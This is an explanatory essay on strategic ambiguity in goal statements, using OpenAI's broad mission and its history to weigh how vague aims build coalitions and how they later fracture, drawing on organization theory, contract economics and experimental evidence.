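# Strategic ambiguity in AI safety goals: how broad aims build coalitions and how they fail

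## Strategic ambiguity and the broad goals of AI organizations

Strategic ambiguity is the practice of deliberately leaving a goal's meaning open, usually so that people who want different things can support it. Diplomats write treaties this way, and several of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) describe their aims in words that hardly anyone would reject. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) collects similar statements from OpenAI's rivals. Google DeepMind says it is "working to ensure AI benefits everyone", and Microsoft promises systems that are "transparent, reliable, and worthy of trust".

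Some hold that broad goals allow cooperation among people who would never agree on the details. Others answer that such goals only postpone the disagreement, which then does more harm when it comes. A more cynical view is that the wording hardly matters, because whoever has power over an organization will decide what it does, regardless of its founding documents.

### Ambiguity, vagueness and generality

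Philosophers of language use "ambiguous" more narrowly than everyday speech, where it covers nearly anything unclear. In their sense, a word is ambiguous when it has several distinct meanings, as "bat" can mean an animal or a club. A word is vague when it has one meaning with unclear boundaries, as with "bald", since no particular number of hairs marks the point where baldness starts. A word is general when it has one clear meaning that leaves out a detail, as "aunt" doesn't specify whether she is a mother's sister or a father's sister.

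These examples come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011), which has another that fits shared goals fairly well. "I ordered filet mignon" does not specify whether the meat should be cooked. Nobody minds this at a butcher's shop, but a restaurant customer who receives a raw steak will protest that the order didn't mean that. Until the plate arrives, neither the customer nor the waiter has any reason to notice that the order left this unspecified.

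The borders between the categories are disputed. Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, classes vagueness as a form of ambiguity in which the possible interpretations are close together. "Taller than 185 cm" and "taller than 186 cm" are similar ways of making "tall" precise, whereas the two meanings of "bat" are unrelated. Whichever label is used, the distance between interpretations affects how easily people can settle a disagreement. Two people who draw the line for "tall" a centimetre apart can compromise on a point in between, but a compromise between two people who want different things from the same goal may satisfy neither of them.

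"Benefits all of humanity" is open in all these ways. "Benefit" is general, since a person can benefit in health, income, freedom or safety. It is also vague in a way that Égré calls multidimensional, because, like "intelligent", it leaves open which qualities count and how to weigh them. "All of humanity" is arguably ambiguous in the strict sense. It can mean humanity as a whole, which a technology might benefit while making millions of individuals worse off, or it can mean each person. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, find the same mixture in "harmful", which can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm and stays vague at the edges even after one picks a kind.

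The loose, everyday sense of "ambiguity" is the practical one for studying shared goals. A goal is ambiguous in this sense if its informed supporters can hold different readings of it, where a reading is a definite interpretation that some of them would defend.

### Leaving a goal open without deceiving anyone

The communication scholar Eric Eisenberg introduced the term "strategic ambiguity" into the study of organizations in 1984. According to *Ambiguity in Organization Theory* (Cappellaro, Compagni and Vaara, 2023), he placed the ambiguity in the relation between speaker, message and audience rather than in the message alone. On this account, ambiguity depends on how far the speaker has narrowed the possible interpretations and whether the audience arrives at the intended one, so length and detail do not determine whether a text is clear.

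A business school in Britain is a modest example. Jarzabkowski, Sillince and Shaw (2010), in *Strategic ambiguity as a rhetorical resource for enabling multiple interests*, followed the school for three years while its staff pursued "internationalization", a goal that different groups understood according to their own interests. The groups alternated between pressing their own interests and accommodating those of others, without converging on a common one. They still managed to act together, though the paper adds "at least of a temporary nature".

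People can set broad goals without intending to deceive. Deception would require a speaker who holds one reading, knows that the audience holds another, and benefits from the mistake. For AI, the most important innocent reason for a broad goal is ignorance. Égré points out that vague words allow people to remain truthful when they are uncertain. A founder who promised in 2015 that advanced AI would reach the public by a particular route, on particular terms, would have been promising more than anyone knew. The organization theorist James March also argued that people's own preferences are often fuzzy, inconsistent and liable to change. If he is right, the author of a broad goal may have no exact intention to hide.

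Ambiguity can also arise by accident and prove useful later. Cappellaro and colleagues cite a study of "quality management", a business fashion that took on many meanings without much collective intent and spread more widely because so many managers could find something in it that suited them. The parties may also leave a point open deliberately, each knowing that the others would interpret it differently, so that no one is deceived.

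Drafts give an outsider the best evidence of whether an ambiguity was deliberate or accidental. In one merger that Cappellaro and colleagues describe, early versions of a principle about which services each site would provide contained more detail than the final version, and the drafters had cut the detail so that people could "sign in comfort". A record of someone proposing more exact wording, and of others rejecting it because they would lose support, would be about as strong. So would private letters in which one person explains the same goal differently to different recipients. Evidence that the ambiguity turned out to be useful is much weaker, because a broad goal helps the people who wrote it whether or not they planned it that way.

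### The goals in OpenAI's own words

OpenAI (2015) introduced itself on December 11, 2015 as a nonprofit research company. Its goal was to develop AI in whatever way would probably do the most good for "humanity as a whole", and as a nonprofit it would not have to earn money for investors. The announcement was partly meant to recruit staff. After describing the goal and the nonprofit structure, OpenAI said it hoped "this is what matters most to the best in the field". It also sought goodwill, and won it from donors who together committed $1 billion. They included Elon Musk, Sam Altman, the investors Reid Hoffman and Peter Thiel, Amazon's cloud-computing business and the Indian technology company Infosys. These donors probably had different ideas of how humanity would benefit.

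On OpenAI's website, that announcement now expresses the belief that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, posted a copy on the day of the announcement in 2015 that instead reads "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely" (Conn, 2015, *OpenAI Announced*). The copy therefore includes a limit on distribution that the current page lacks, and "safely" is the only form of the word "safe" anywhere in the announcement. Without a record of who made the change, when and why, the two versions cannot establish a motive. OpenAI also stated its concern with safety openly in its filings for 2016 and 2017, which include the aim to "help the world build safe AI technology" and which Fortune (2026) reviewed along with the later changes to the mission.

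In 2018 OpenAI published a Charter, a page of principles for carrying out its mission to "ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI)" benefits "all of humanity". The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but it does not define the benefit. It also does not define "safe", "value-aligned" or "safety-conscious", though the last two determine when OpenAI would have to stop competing with another developer and start helping it.

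The whole field uses those words. "AI safety" can mean preventing catastrophes, and Felstead mainly uses it this way, for dangers such as AI-assisted weapons, cyberattacks and systems that escape human oversight. It can also include preventing harm from biased or unreliable software already in use. "Alignment" usually means making an AI system pursue the goals people intend. This definition doesn't specify whether those people are the developer, the customer or everybody, so two researchers can both work on alignment and disagree about whom the system should obey.

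### OpenAI from 2015 to 2026

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit corporation, with Musk and Altman as co-chairs. The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits* reproduces its certificate of incorporation, which states that the corporation is "not organized for the private gain of any person". Musk left the board in 2018. In 2019 OpenAI created a "capped-profit" arm under the nonprofit's control, which limited investors' returns to a fixed multiple of their investment, and Microsoft became its main backer. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. In October 2025, after negotiations with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, the capped-profit arm became a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance a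 stated public benefit against shareholders' interests. The nonprofit kept control. Musk had sued in 2024, alleging that Altman and OpenAI had broken a commitment to keep the laboratory a nonprofit, and the case went to trial in Oakland in April 2026. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that, after three weeks of hearings and two hours of deliberation, an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and that the judge adopted the finding and dismissed the claims.

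The jurors answered only the questions about the time limit and never reached the allegations, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026), so the verdict did not settle what the founders had promised. The lawsuit made many internal documents public, including emails between the founders, which makes OpenAI the best-documented case of a broad AI goal under strain. But it is a single case, and the litigants chose much of what the public has seen.

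### Four readings and four decisions

People can sincerely share the goal that AGI "benefits all of humanity" and still be unable to settle an argument by appealing to it, because it has four readings that each find some support in OpenAI's own texts. The first is to avoid catastrophe, and the Charter commits OpenAI to "the research required to make AGI safe". The second is to spread access and power widely, and the Charter rejects uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". The third is to share the financial gains, which could be read into the founders' 2015 aim to "build value for everyone rather than shareholders". The fourth is to reach AGI before a less careful builder does. The Charter expresses concern about a late race to AGI and says that OpenAI must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities".

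For each reading, the answers below are the ones that a person who held only that reading would most naturally give when faced with four decisions. Real people usually combine several readings and could reason their way to other answers.

| Decision | Avoid catastrophe | Spread access and power widely | Share the financial gains | Arrive before a less careful builder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruit top researchers | Yes: they can make the system safe | Yes: otherwise a rich company hires them all | Yes: without them there are no gains | Yes: without them someone else gets there first |
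| Publish a powerful model | No, until tests show that it is safe | Yes: anyone can then use and study it | No: sell access and share the income | No: rivals would catch up |
| Take investors' money | Only if investors get no say over safety | No: a few owners would gain control | Yes, with a ceiling on their returns | Yes, on whatever terms bring it soonest |
| Let the company collapse | Yes, if carrying on is more dangerous | Yes, unless one large company picks up the pieces | No: nothing would remain to share | No: it would leave the field to others |

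All four people say yes to the first decision without having to ask each other why. OpenAI was in this situation in December 2015, when its main task was hiring. The other three are dividing decisions, choices whose answer depends on how someone reads the shared goal. Until one comes up, the four can work as a coalition, acting together while keeping partly different aims. Once one does, the mission statement can't settle the disagreement, because each of them can sincerely quote it in support of their own answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues use the term "coalition fracture" for a related event, in which someone fixes the meaning of a term whose openness had let people coordinate.

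The agreement on recruiting is limited because it holds only among people who already accept that OpenAI should exist. Someone who fears catastrophe enough might think that gathering the best researchers in one place to build AGI is exactly the wrong thing to do, and would never have joined. A broad goal still turns away some people while attracting those who can accept the next step.

The answers do not sort the four people into two fixed camps either. The person worried about catastrophe agrees with the racer that a powerful model should not be published, but disagrees about whether the company can be allowed to collapse. Holders of the third and fourth readings give much the same answers throughout the table, but they differ on the terms for investors. Both accept a cap on returns, like the one OpenAI adopted in 2019, as long as the company can raise enough money. They disagree if investors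 will invest only without a cap. Agreement on decisions, even several in a row, is therefore poor evidence that people share a reading.

Some would object that OpenAI's goal was never this open. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, part of a campaign over the company's restructuring, defends a "plain reading" of the founding articles on which OpenAI has an enforceable duty to put the public's interests ahead of investors'. The nonprofit form and the ban on private gain support that reading, and they narrow the third row of the table considerably. They do much less to narrow the second and fourth, because someone fully committed to putting the public first may still not know whether the public is better off with a powerful model published or withheld.

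OpenAI's leaders tried to be more definite about some of these choices. In 2015 they wrote that researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work". By 2018 they expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", which moved the company partway from the second reading to the first. Under the Charter, OpenAI would stop competing with another project and start assisting it if that project came close to AGI first, and a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". But the promise covers only a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project", and the Charter doesn't name anyone with the authority to judge which projects qualify. Someone who wants to race to AGI and thinks every rival is careless could therefore accept the clause without ever expecting to act on it.

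## The case that broad goals make cooperation possible

Defenders of broad goals think a group usually loses too much time and too many people if it has to agree on what a goal means before starting work. Their argument has four premises. First, people with different aims can gain from working together. Second, some of them would leave, or never join, if they first had to agree on the goal's meaning. Third, most of the decisions they make together would be the same under every interpretation. Fourth, by the time a decision depends on the interpretation, they will know more than they did at the start and can settle the meaning then.

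OpenAI's founding fits the first two premises fairly well. A researcher who wanted to prevent a catastrophe and another who wanted everyone to have access to AI both needed computers, colleagues and money, and neither alone was likely to attract $1 billion in pledges. If the 2015 announcement had promised to withhold every powerful model until tests showed it was safe, the researcher who wanted wide access might have gone elsewhere, and a promise to publish everything might have put off the one worried about catastrophe.

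Simple arithmetic can help judge whether either of them was wise to join. Suppose a researcher expects 10 units of benefit from the joint work and keeps that benefit whatever happens later. If a dividing decision comes up, she has an even chance of losing the argument, and losing would do 40 units of harm. Her expected harm is 20 times the probability that such a decision comes up, so joining makes sense as long as that probability is below one half. If she thinks that losing could contribute to a catastrophe, and puts the harm at 1,000 units, the probability has to be below 2 percent. She might still join if she believes that others would build the same technology without her, because staying away would then prevent very little of the harm.

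The case for broad goals therefore depends heavily on the premise that few decisions divide the coalition, and it depends on that premise most for the people who fear the worst outcomes.

### Eisenberg's argument against clarity

Eisenberg argued in 1984 that clarity is "not a sensible standard" for judging whether people or organizations communicate effectively, because speakers usually want several things at once. A manager who announces a reorganization wants the staff to understand it, but she also wants to avoid humiliating the department that will shrink and to be able to change the plan in a month. *The co-presence of clarity and ambiguity in strategic corporate communication* quotes Eisenberg's remark that individuals have "multiple, often conflicting goals", which they try to satisfy well enough without maximizing any of them. If being understood is only one of those goals, a speaker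 can be unclear and still communicate effectively.

Eisenberg thought ambiguity helped organizations in two ways. He called the first "unified diversity". An organization needs its members to work toward roughly the same goals but also to be free to adapt when circumstances change. He proposed that ambiguity fosters "agreement on abstractions without limiting specific interpretations" (quoted in The Uncertainty Project's *What is the right amount of 'Strategic Ambiguity'?*, 2023). A hospital's surgeons and accountants can all support "better care" while the surgeons think of new equipment and the accountants think of shorter waiting lists.

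According to Cappellaro and colleagues, Eisenberg observed that people tend to interpret an ambiguous message in their own terms, which makes them feel an affinity with the speaker and become more willing to work with that person. This seems plausible, but the affinity depends partly on the listener's guess about what the speaker meant, and nothing in the process ensures that the guess is correct.

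The second benefit was that ambiguity makes change easier. Members of an organization can keep a sense of continuity while its goals shift, because the wording they agreed to stays the same. In a paper whose abstract appears in Social Science Space's *Visionary Ambiguity and Strategic Change* (2012), Dennis Gioia, Rajiv Nag and Kevin Corley similarly argue that leaders can use an ambiguous vision statement to start a major change. OpenAI's retreat from publishing between 2015 and 2018 is an example, because the company could describe both the old policy and the new one as benefiting humanity. However, someone who joined because of the old policy may not have experienced this as continuity.

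Eisenberg's third function for ambiguity, preserving privileged positions, fits less well with the idea that ambiguity helps people cooperate. In his article, he argued from the nature of communication in organizations and did not compare organizations with clear goals to those with ambiguous ones, so the claim that ambiguity helps needs support from elsewhere.

### Acting together without agreeing

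Richard Cyert and James March had already described, in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), how companies get by without settling their internal conflicts. They treated a firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, customers and suppliers with conflicting demands, whereas economists commonly treated it as having a single goal, profit. They thought the coalition seldom resolves those conflicts. Each department looks after its own goal, and everyone accepts results that are good enough. The firm also attends to its goals one at a time. When customers complain about late deliveries, the factory rushes their orders through. When the factory manager then complains about the disruption, the firm goes back to a steady schedule. Nobody has to work out how much disruption a faster delivery is worth. Having more money and staff time than it strictly needs, which Cyert and March called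 organizational slack, helps the firm give every group enough to keep it in the coalition.

An AI company can take turns in this way too, by spending a few months mostly on safety tests and the next few mostly on products. Taking turns works less well for irreversible decisions. A company that withholds a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) in March can publish them in June, but it can't get them back once outsiders have downloaded them. People who want wide access can therefore let the cautious side go first and still get their way later, but if the weights are released first, the cautious side can't get its way later.

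In *Communication, Meaning, and Organized Action* (1986), Anne Donnellon, Barbara Gray and Michel Bougon concluded that people can act together without sharing an understanding of their situation, contrary to what many organization theorists had assumed. They studied how members of a simulated organization talked one another into joint action. The members' interpretations only needed to be "equifinal", meaning that they differ but lead to the same action. For example, one employee may vote for a strike to get a raise and another to punish a manager. Speakers encouraged joint action by using metaphors and indirect wording, which left listeners free to supply their own reasons.

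The four readings of OpenAI's mission were equifinal for its early recruiting, since each was a reason to hire the best researchers. But interpretations are equifinal only with respect to a particular action. The two strikers will disagree about whether to keep striking if the manager offers a raise but stays in the job.

The best-known argument of this kind is the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's account, from the 1990s, of what he called incompletely theorized agreements. People can agree on a law without agreeing on the theory behind it. For example, some may support protecting endangered species because they believe in duties to nature, and others because they hope to find new medicines. People can also accept an abstract principle, such as free speech or equality, without agreeing on what it requires in particular cases. Constitutions contain many such principles.

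Sunstein's argument supports broad missions less than one might expect, because he was mainly defending agreement on particulars. He advises judges who are deadlocked over theory to decide the concrete case instead. A party that loses a narrow ruling loses only that case and keeps its principles, which makes the loss easier to accept. OpenAI's founders instead agreed on the principle and left the particulars for later. Constitutions do the same, but countries that have them normally also have courts that can decide what the principle requires in a given case. OpenAI's Charter gave nobody outside the company that role, and it didn't say who inside the company had it.

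Judges can also leave a question open until they know more. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe "decisional minimalism", in which judges rule only on the dispute at hand and avoid theoretical pronouncements, so that later courts can still debate the deeper question. Courts can also decline to hear a case that has come too early. In management research, Ferraro, Etzion and Gehman recommend tackling large social problems with "robust action", meaning moves that commit nobody and keep future options open.

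The founders of an AI laboratory in 2015 had good reasons to think this way, because nobody knew what AGI would look like or who would be close to building it. Waiting helps much more with questions of fact than with disagreements about values. Two people who disagree about publishing a model may agree once better tests show whether it would help someone make a weapon. But no test will show whether a large gain for humanity as a whole justifies making millions of people worse off, so two people who disagreed about that in 2015 can expect to disagree about it ten years later, even with much better data.

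### Evidence from three organizations

Researchers have mostly tested these ideas by following one organization at a time. In a 1993 paper, Noshir Contractor and Matthew Ehrlich studied the birth of "a $50-million experiment", a loosely coupled organization whose parts depended little on each other. They described how a balance of ambiguity and precision could unite people with different interests in it. OpenAI in 2015 seems much like this organization, since it was also new and had a lot of money and varied supporters. But ambiguity is easier to maintain under loose coupling, because people who rarely depend on each other rarely have to choose between their interpretations. A company that puts most of its computing power into training one model has to make many more choices jointly.

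In *Strategic ambiguity in communicating public sector change*, Leitch and Davenport (2002) drew on an extensive case study of New Zealand's main science-funding agency during a period of major change. They argue that ambiguity can help a public body manage stakeholders with competing demands, and can prompt those stakeholders to respond in varied and creative ways. A funder that words its goals loosely may receive proposals its staff would never have thought of, which it would not get if it specified exactly what research it wanted.

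This works partly because the funder still chooses. Scientists may interpret the goal however they like when they apply, and the agency then decides which interpretations to fund. A broad goal is much less risky when everyone knows who will make that selection. Davenport and Leitch returned to the agency in a 2005 paper that described strategic ambiguity as a "delegation of authority". They also suggested, according to Jarzabkowski and colleagues, a link between ambiguity and opportunities for resistance, since people who are free to interpret a goal can interpret it in ways that the people who set it dislike.

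Jarzabkowski and colleagues' own study of the British business school that wanted to "internationalize" is the most detailed of the three. They conducted 34 interviews, observed 10 meetings and collected over 1,000 pages of material. Junior academics at the school valued internationalization as a background to their careers. Senior academics thought they had already achieved it by publishing in international journals. Administrators wanted student exchanges, and senior managers wanted an international reputation. None of these positions changed in three years, but the way people talked about the goal did, sometimes within a single conversation.

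| How people talked about the goal | Example from the school | Effect on joint action |
|---|---|---|
| As their own group's interest, ignoring the others | Senior academics counted their existing publications as internationalization | None: each group carried on with its own work |
| As their own group's interest, against the others | Administrators complained that academics cared only about research | Groups resisted each other's plans |
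| As something broad enough for everybody | Managers spoke of becoming "a truly international school" | Friendly discussion without commitments |
| As one specific target, for the time being | All groups accepted that accreditation mattered to the school | Joint work until the accreditors had visited |

The specific target came from an international agency, which had withheld full accreditation partly because it saw too little international content in the school's teaching. The agency was due to return in 2005. The committee in charge of the goal had struggled to decide anything, and one member admitted that "we haven't got a clue what it means to be an international school". Seeking accreditation gave the committee a concrete task. The dean sent staff "hymn sheets" of points to learn for the visit and told them that "you need to get the words right". In rehearsals, a coach steered academics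 away from talking about their research and towards international teaching. The school won its accreditation and celebrated with champagne, and then everyone's attention moved to a national assessment of research quality.

The broadest way of talking, which is also the closest to a mission statement, produced goodwill but no joint action. People acted together only when someone offered a narrow target with a deadline. Jarzabkowski and colleagues still give ambiguity some of the credit, because academics could work for a definition of internationalization they didn't believe in as long as they knew it was temporary. On this account, the open goal kept them in the coalition between targets, and the targets got them to act together. The open goal couldn't make them give up anything lasting. When managers offered academics extra pay to teach abroad, some took offence, and a frustrated manager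 said you could "throw money at people" without any effect.

The same three researchers, Sillince, Jarzabkowski and Shaw, also wrote about a business school's internationalization in *Shaping Strategic Action Through the Rhetorical Construction and Exploitation of Ambiguity*. They distinguish "protective" ambiguity, which appeals to common values to shield a group's own interests, from "invitational" ambiguity, which appeals to those values to get others to take part. The distinction is useful because the same phrase can serve both purposes. However, the setting is so similar that the paper adds little independent evidence.

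The business school is one well-documented case, which is enough to refute the claim that people must agree on a goal's meaning before they can act together. It can't show how often ambiguity helps, or whether the school would have done better with a clear goal. Jarzabkowski and colleagues chose the school because its goal was ambiguous, and they could follow it for three years because it stayed together. A group that broke up over definitions in its first month would have been much harder to study. The stakes were also modest, since the academics could go back to their research after the visit and nobody risked losing control of the school.

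Success is also hard to judge when a goal can mean many things, because its supporters can usually find one meaning that they have achieved. Jarzabkowski and colleagues mention research by Mark Zbaracki on "total quality management", a term loose enough that people could proclaim its success because of one good project while overlooking five failures.

Research on business contracts provides evidence from more than one organization. In *Effects of Contract Ambiguity in Interorganizational Governance*, Zheng, Griffith and colleagues (2020) combined three studies of franchising, in which a company licenses its brand and methods to local operators. They concluded that ambiguity about a party's obligations can encourage the two sides to solve problems jointly, deter them from suing each other, and so improve performance. This is stronger support than any of the case studies can give, but for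 a narrower claim. A franchisor and an operator both want more sales, and their contract leaves open who must do what to achieve them, whereas OpenAI's mission leaves open what the work is for. Having fewer lawsuits also has a drawback when the public might want a court to enforce the ambiguous obligation.

### When someone fixes the meaning

If a coalition holds together because its goal is open to interpretation, defining the goal can break it apart. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this coalition fracture, and they take their examples from well outside business. The slogan "we are the 99%" brought together people who were angry about debt, housing, wages or the political influence of the rich. The sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher of science James Griesemer coined the term "boundary objects" for shared categories that are loose enough for different communities to use in their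 own ways. Diplomats leave clauses open for similar reasons. In each case, a precise definition would show some participants that the others had meant something different.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues worry that AI systems will accidentally remove the ambiguity that helps people cooperate. They cite Diane Coyle and Adrian Weller on machine learning in public policy. A justice minister can promise both less crime and fairer treatment of suspects without saying how much of one to give up for the other. The developers of software that helps decide whom to release on bail have to choose, and then the people who supported the minister for different reasons can see which of them lost. Chemists may face a small version of the same problem, because software that plans how to make a molecule requires one fixed definition of "similar" molecules, whereas laboratories had previously coordinated using a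 looser idea.

The definition itself may not cause the harm. The minister's supporters disagreed before anyone wrote the software, and an unstated trade-off was already harming some suspects. Whether a fracture is a loss depends on what the coalition would otherwise have done. Protesters who share a slogan may achieve most of what they want by turning up in large numbers, and forcing them to rank their grievances would sacrifce that for little in return. But people who run a court system have to make the trade-off in every case, with or without a definition. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that some disambiguation is necessary and describe their contribution as "conceptual and diagnostic". They give reasons to expect fractures, but they don't document a coalition that broke up because a model fixed the meaning of its shared terms.

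Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, has trained its models with a written list of principles. He and colleagues asked a panel of independently trained AI models to apply those principles to a set of scenarios, and the models disagreed about what counts as "humanity's benefit" in 85 percent of the scenarios. That phrase is close to OpenAI's mission, so the result counts against the hope that different readings of the mission will usually lead to the same decision.

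The figure doesn't apply directly to people running an organization, because it comes from scenarios put to an AI model and not from a sample of a company's decisions, many of which are about hiring, equipment and office space. Colleagues can also talk to each other and compromise, which separate models can't do. Even so, most of what a laboratory does in a year would probably look the same on any reading of its mission. But a company that trains its models on broad principles loses some of this protection. Its staff may never have to say what benefits humanity in a particular case, while the model has to act on some answer whenever a user's request depends on it.

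How rarely members disagree is also the wrong measure if the few decisions that divide them matter most. By the end of 2023, OpenAI had faced a version of all three dividing decisions in the earlier table: whether to publish its models, whether to take investors' money, and whether to risk the company's collapse. These were a tiny share of the decisions it made in eight years. But for the researcher who put the harm of losing at 1,000, one such decision at even odds carries an expected loss of 500, compared with the benefit of 10 for which she joined.

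## The case that broad goals postpone a dispute and make it costlier

Critics of broad goals think that, unlike the researcher in that calculation, most people who join a coalition don't know what they could lose, because everyone around them endorses the same words. These critics also think the potential loss grows the longer the disagreement goes unnoticed.

Suppose an engineer and a researcher join a new laboratory that promises to build AI for everyone's benefit. The engineer wants to publish the models so that anyone can use them. The researcher wants to prevent a catastrophe and would withhold dangerous models. Each hears the other repeat the promise and concludes that they agree. The engineer turns down a better-paid job, the researcher gives up a university post, and both tell friends and donors that the laboratory deserves their trust. They don't discuss publication because the laboratory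 has nothing worth publishing yet. Six years later it has a model that might help someone make a weapon, a rival is about to release something similar, and the managers want a decision by Friday. Each now thinks the other is breaking the promise, because the engineer always took it to mean openness and the researcher took it to mean caution.

Nobody in this story lies, but the delay still does damage. It makes parting harder, since both have built careers around the laboratory, and it turns a difference of opinion into an accusation, since each has spent six years believing that the other agreed. Defenders of broad goals expect people to know more by the time a decision depends on the goal's meaning, and these two do know more about the model. But they have lost the chance to part on good terms and join different laboratories with little disruption.

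Abdallah and Langley (2014), in *The Double Edge of Ambiguity in Strategic Planning*, observed something similar in a cultural organization that had adopted an ambiguous strategic plan. The ambiguity helped at first because members set to work on their own interpretations of the plan, but over time their enthusiasm led to internal contradictions and overextension. Overextension can happen without anyone feeling betrayed, because if every department can cite the plan in support of its own project, the organization may take on more than it can finish. Abdallah and Langley write that an ambiguous strategy "may contain the seeds of its own dissolution", but they describe a cycle in which organizations adopt a strategy, run into trouble and change direction. That outcome is much milder than a coalition breaking up, and the evidence comes from a single case.

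### Who decides what a contract leaves out

In 1983 the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart asked why one company would buy another instead of signing a contract with it. In *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) recalls that formal theory at the time dealt only with complete contracts, which cover everything that can happen. Real contracts are "poorly worded, ambiguous, and leave out important things". Grossman and Hart therefore asked who has the right to decide about whatever a contract leaves out. They called this right residual control and concluded that owning something means having that right over it.

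Hart's example is a power plant that burns coal from a nearby mine. The plant needs pure coal, but coal can contain many impurities, and the contract can't list them all. Ten years later the impurity that matters turns out to be ash. Coal with a lot of ash is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn, and the contract allows the mine's owner to deliver it. The mine's owner can now demand a high price for switching to cleaner coal, because the plant stands next to this mine and bringing in coal from another would be expensive. Economists call this the hold-up problem. A plant owner who foresees it may build halfway between several mines, even though transport will cost more, or may buy the mine and gain the right to decide what kind of coal to dig. Buying the mine has a drawback too, since a mine manager who needs the new owner's permission to try an idea, and has to share the gains, has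 less reason to come up with one.

A mission statement leaves nearly everything undecided, and a researcher who builds her career at one laboratory depends on it much as a power plant built next to a mine depends on that mine. If she spends six years improving a company's models, she can't take them with her when she leaves. If the mission statement doesn't cover whether to publish them, whoever controls the models and the computers decides.

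The researcher is in a worse position than the plant's owner. In the theory, the owner expects a hold-up and can plan for it. A researcher who believes that everyone shares her reading of the goal sees nothing to plan for, so she commits fully to work that depends on that reading.

Adding detail doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny studied the contracts that American governments sign with private prison companies. These contain detailed rules on food, hygiene, health care and education, but too few on the use of force and the quality of guards. A company can therefore save money by hiring cheap, unqualified guards without breaking its contract. Hart doubts that making the prison a nonprofit would fully solve this, because managers could spend the savings on higher salaries. OpenAI's nonprofit form likewise left open which policies would benefit the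 public.

People who can't agree on what a goal requires may still agree on who will decide. Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg found that contracts between start-ups and venture capitalists often settle this in advance. If earnings or net worth fall below a set level, the investor may take control of the board, and if the company does well, the founder keeps control. An AI laboratory could agree in advance that a safety committee takes over under certain conditions. However, a court can check a company's earnings much more easily than whether a model is dangerous. Anyone who expects the committee to rule against them also has a reason to object before joining, so the parties may end up arguing about who gets control instead of what the goal means.

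### Why the losing side feels cheated

The original theory assumes that the parties are rational and that, when a gap in the contract causes trouble, they bargain their way to an efficient result. The harm comes earlier, when fear of a hold-up discourages someone from investing. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole then showed that fully rational parties could write clever procedures into their contracts that would make ownership unnecessary. Hart knows of nobody who has used one, and he concluded that a better theory had to give up the assumption of full rationality.

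*Contracts as Reference Points* (Hart and Moore, 2008) presents a theory in which a contract shapes what people feel entitled to. Someone who gets less than that resents it and retaliates by "shading", which means doing a worse job without breaking the contract. Hart and Moore assume that each side feels entitled to the best outcome the contract permits.

For instance, suppose a buyer values a product at 20, and the seller's cost will turn out to be either 10 or 16. A contract that lets the buyer choose any price from 10 to 16 makes a sale possible in both cases. But if the cost is 10 and the buyer pays 10, the seller resents getting 6 less than the maximum price. If the seller retaliates by destroying half that much value for the buyer, the buyer loses 3. Fixing the price at 10 in advance avoids the resentment but rules out a sale when the cost is 16. With these numbers, the fixed price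 is better for the buyer if the chance of a high cost is below three in seven.

Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (2011), in *Contracts as Reference Points*, tested the theory on students in Zurich who played buyers and sellers for real money. Buyers chose between a fixed price and a price range, and sellers competed in an auction for the contracts. After learning the price, the seller chose whether to deliver normal or low quality. Low quality cost the seller an extra 5 points and the buyer 40, so a purely selfish seller would never choose it. When sellers' costs were low, they delivered normal quality in 94 percent of trades under fixed prices but only 75 percent under price ranges, even though buyers paid more under ranges, about 51 points on average against 41. Overall, buyers earned more with fixed prices, 77.9 points against 68.9, although Fehr and colleagues note that other costs and probabilities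 could reverse this.

A goal with several readings is like the wide price range, because each member can feel entitled to the reading they like best. The experiment suggests that people who feel cheated will pay to hurt the other side, which supports the last step of the story about the engineer and the researcher. The researcher may feel even more resentment than the sellers did, because the sellers knew the range allowed a low price, while the researcher thought the goal had only one meaning.

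Two further results complicate the lesson. When the experimenters lowered the top of the price range from 140 to 95, sellers shaded less, so ruling out the most extreme readings of a goal might help even if several readings remain. When a random draw replaced the auction, sellers shaded significantly under fixed prices too. Exact terms prevented resentment only if people had competed for them and so accepted them as fair. A laboratory's founders don't bid for its mission, and an exact goal that the richest donor dictated might also cause plenty of resentment.

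### Goal ambiguity in US federal agencies

Even if the dispute never comes, a vague goal may make an organization less effective. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people perform better with specific, difficult goals than when told to do their best, but most of those studies concern individuals or small groups with simple numerical targets.

The best-known test on large public organizations is Chun and Rainey's *Goal ambiguity and organizational performance in US Federal agencies* (2005). Earlier researchers had mostly asked managers how clear their goals were, and government managers tended to say they were clear. Chun and Rainey instead measured four kinds of ambiguity without asking managers, and compared them with four measures of performance from a 2000 survey of federal employees: managerial effectiveness, customer service, productivity and quality of work. Jung (2009) gives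 details of the measures and results.

| What is unclear | How Chun and Rainey measured it | Employees' ratings where it was higher |
|---|---|---|
| What the mission says | Readability score of the mission statement | Better for managerial effectiveness and customer service |
| What the agency must do to carry out its mission | Pages of rules it issues per page of legislation | Worse on all four measures |
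| Whether the agency is succeeding | Share of performance indicators that are subjective or count workload instead of results | Worse on all four measures |
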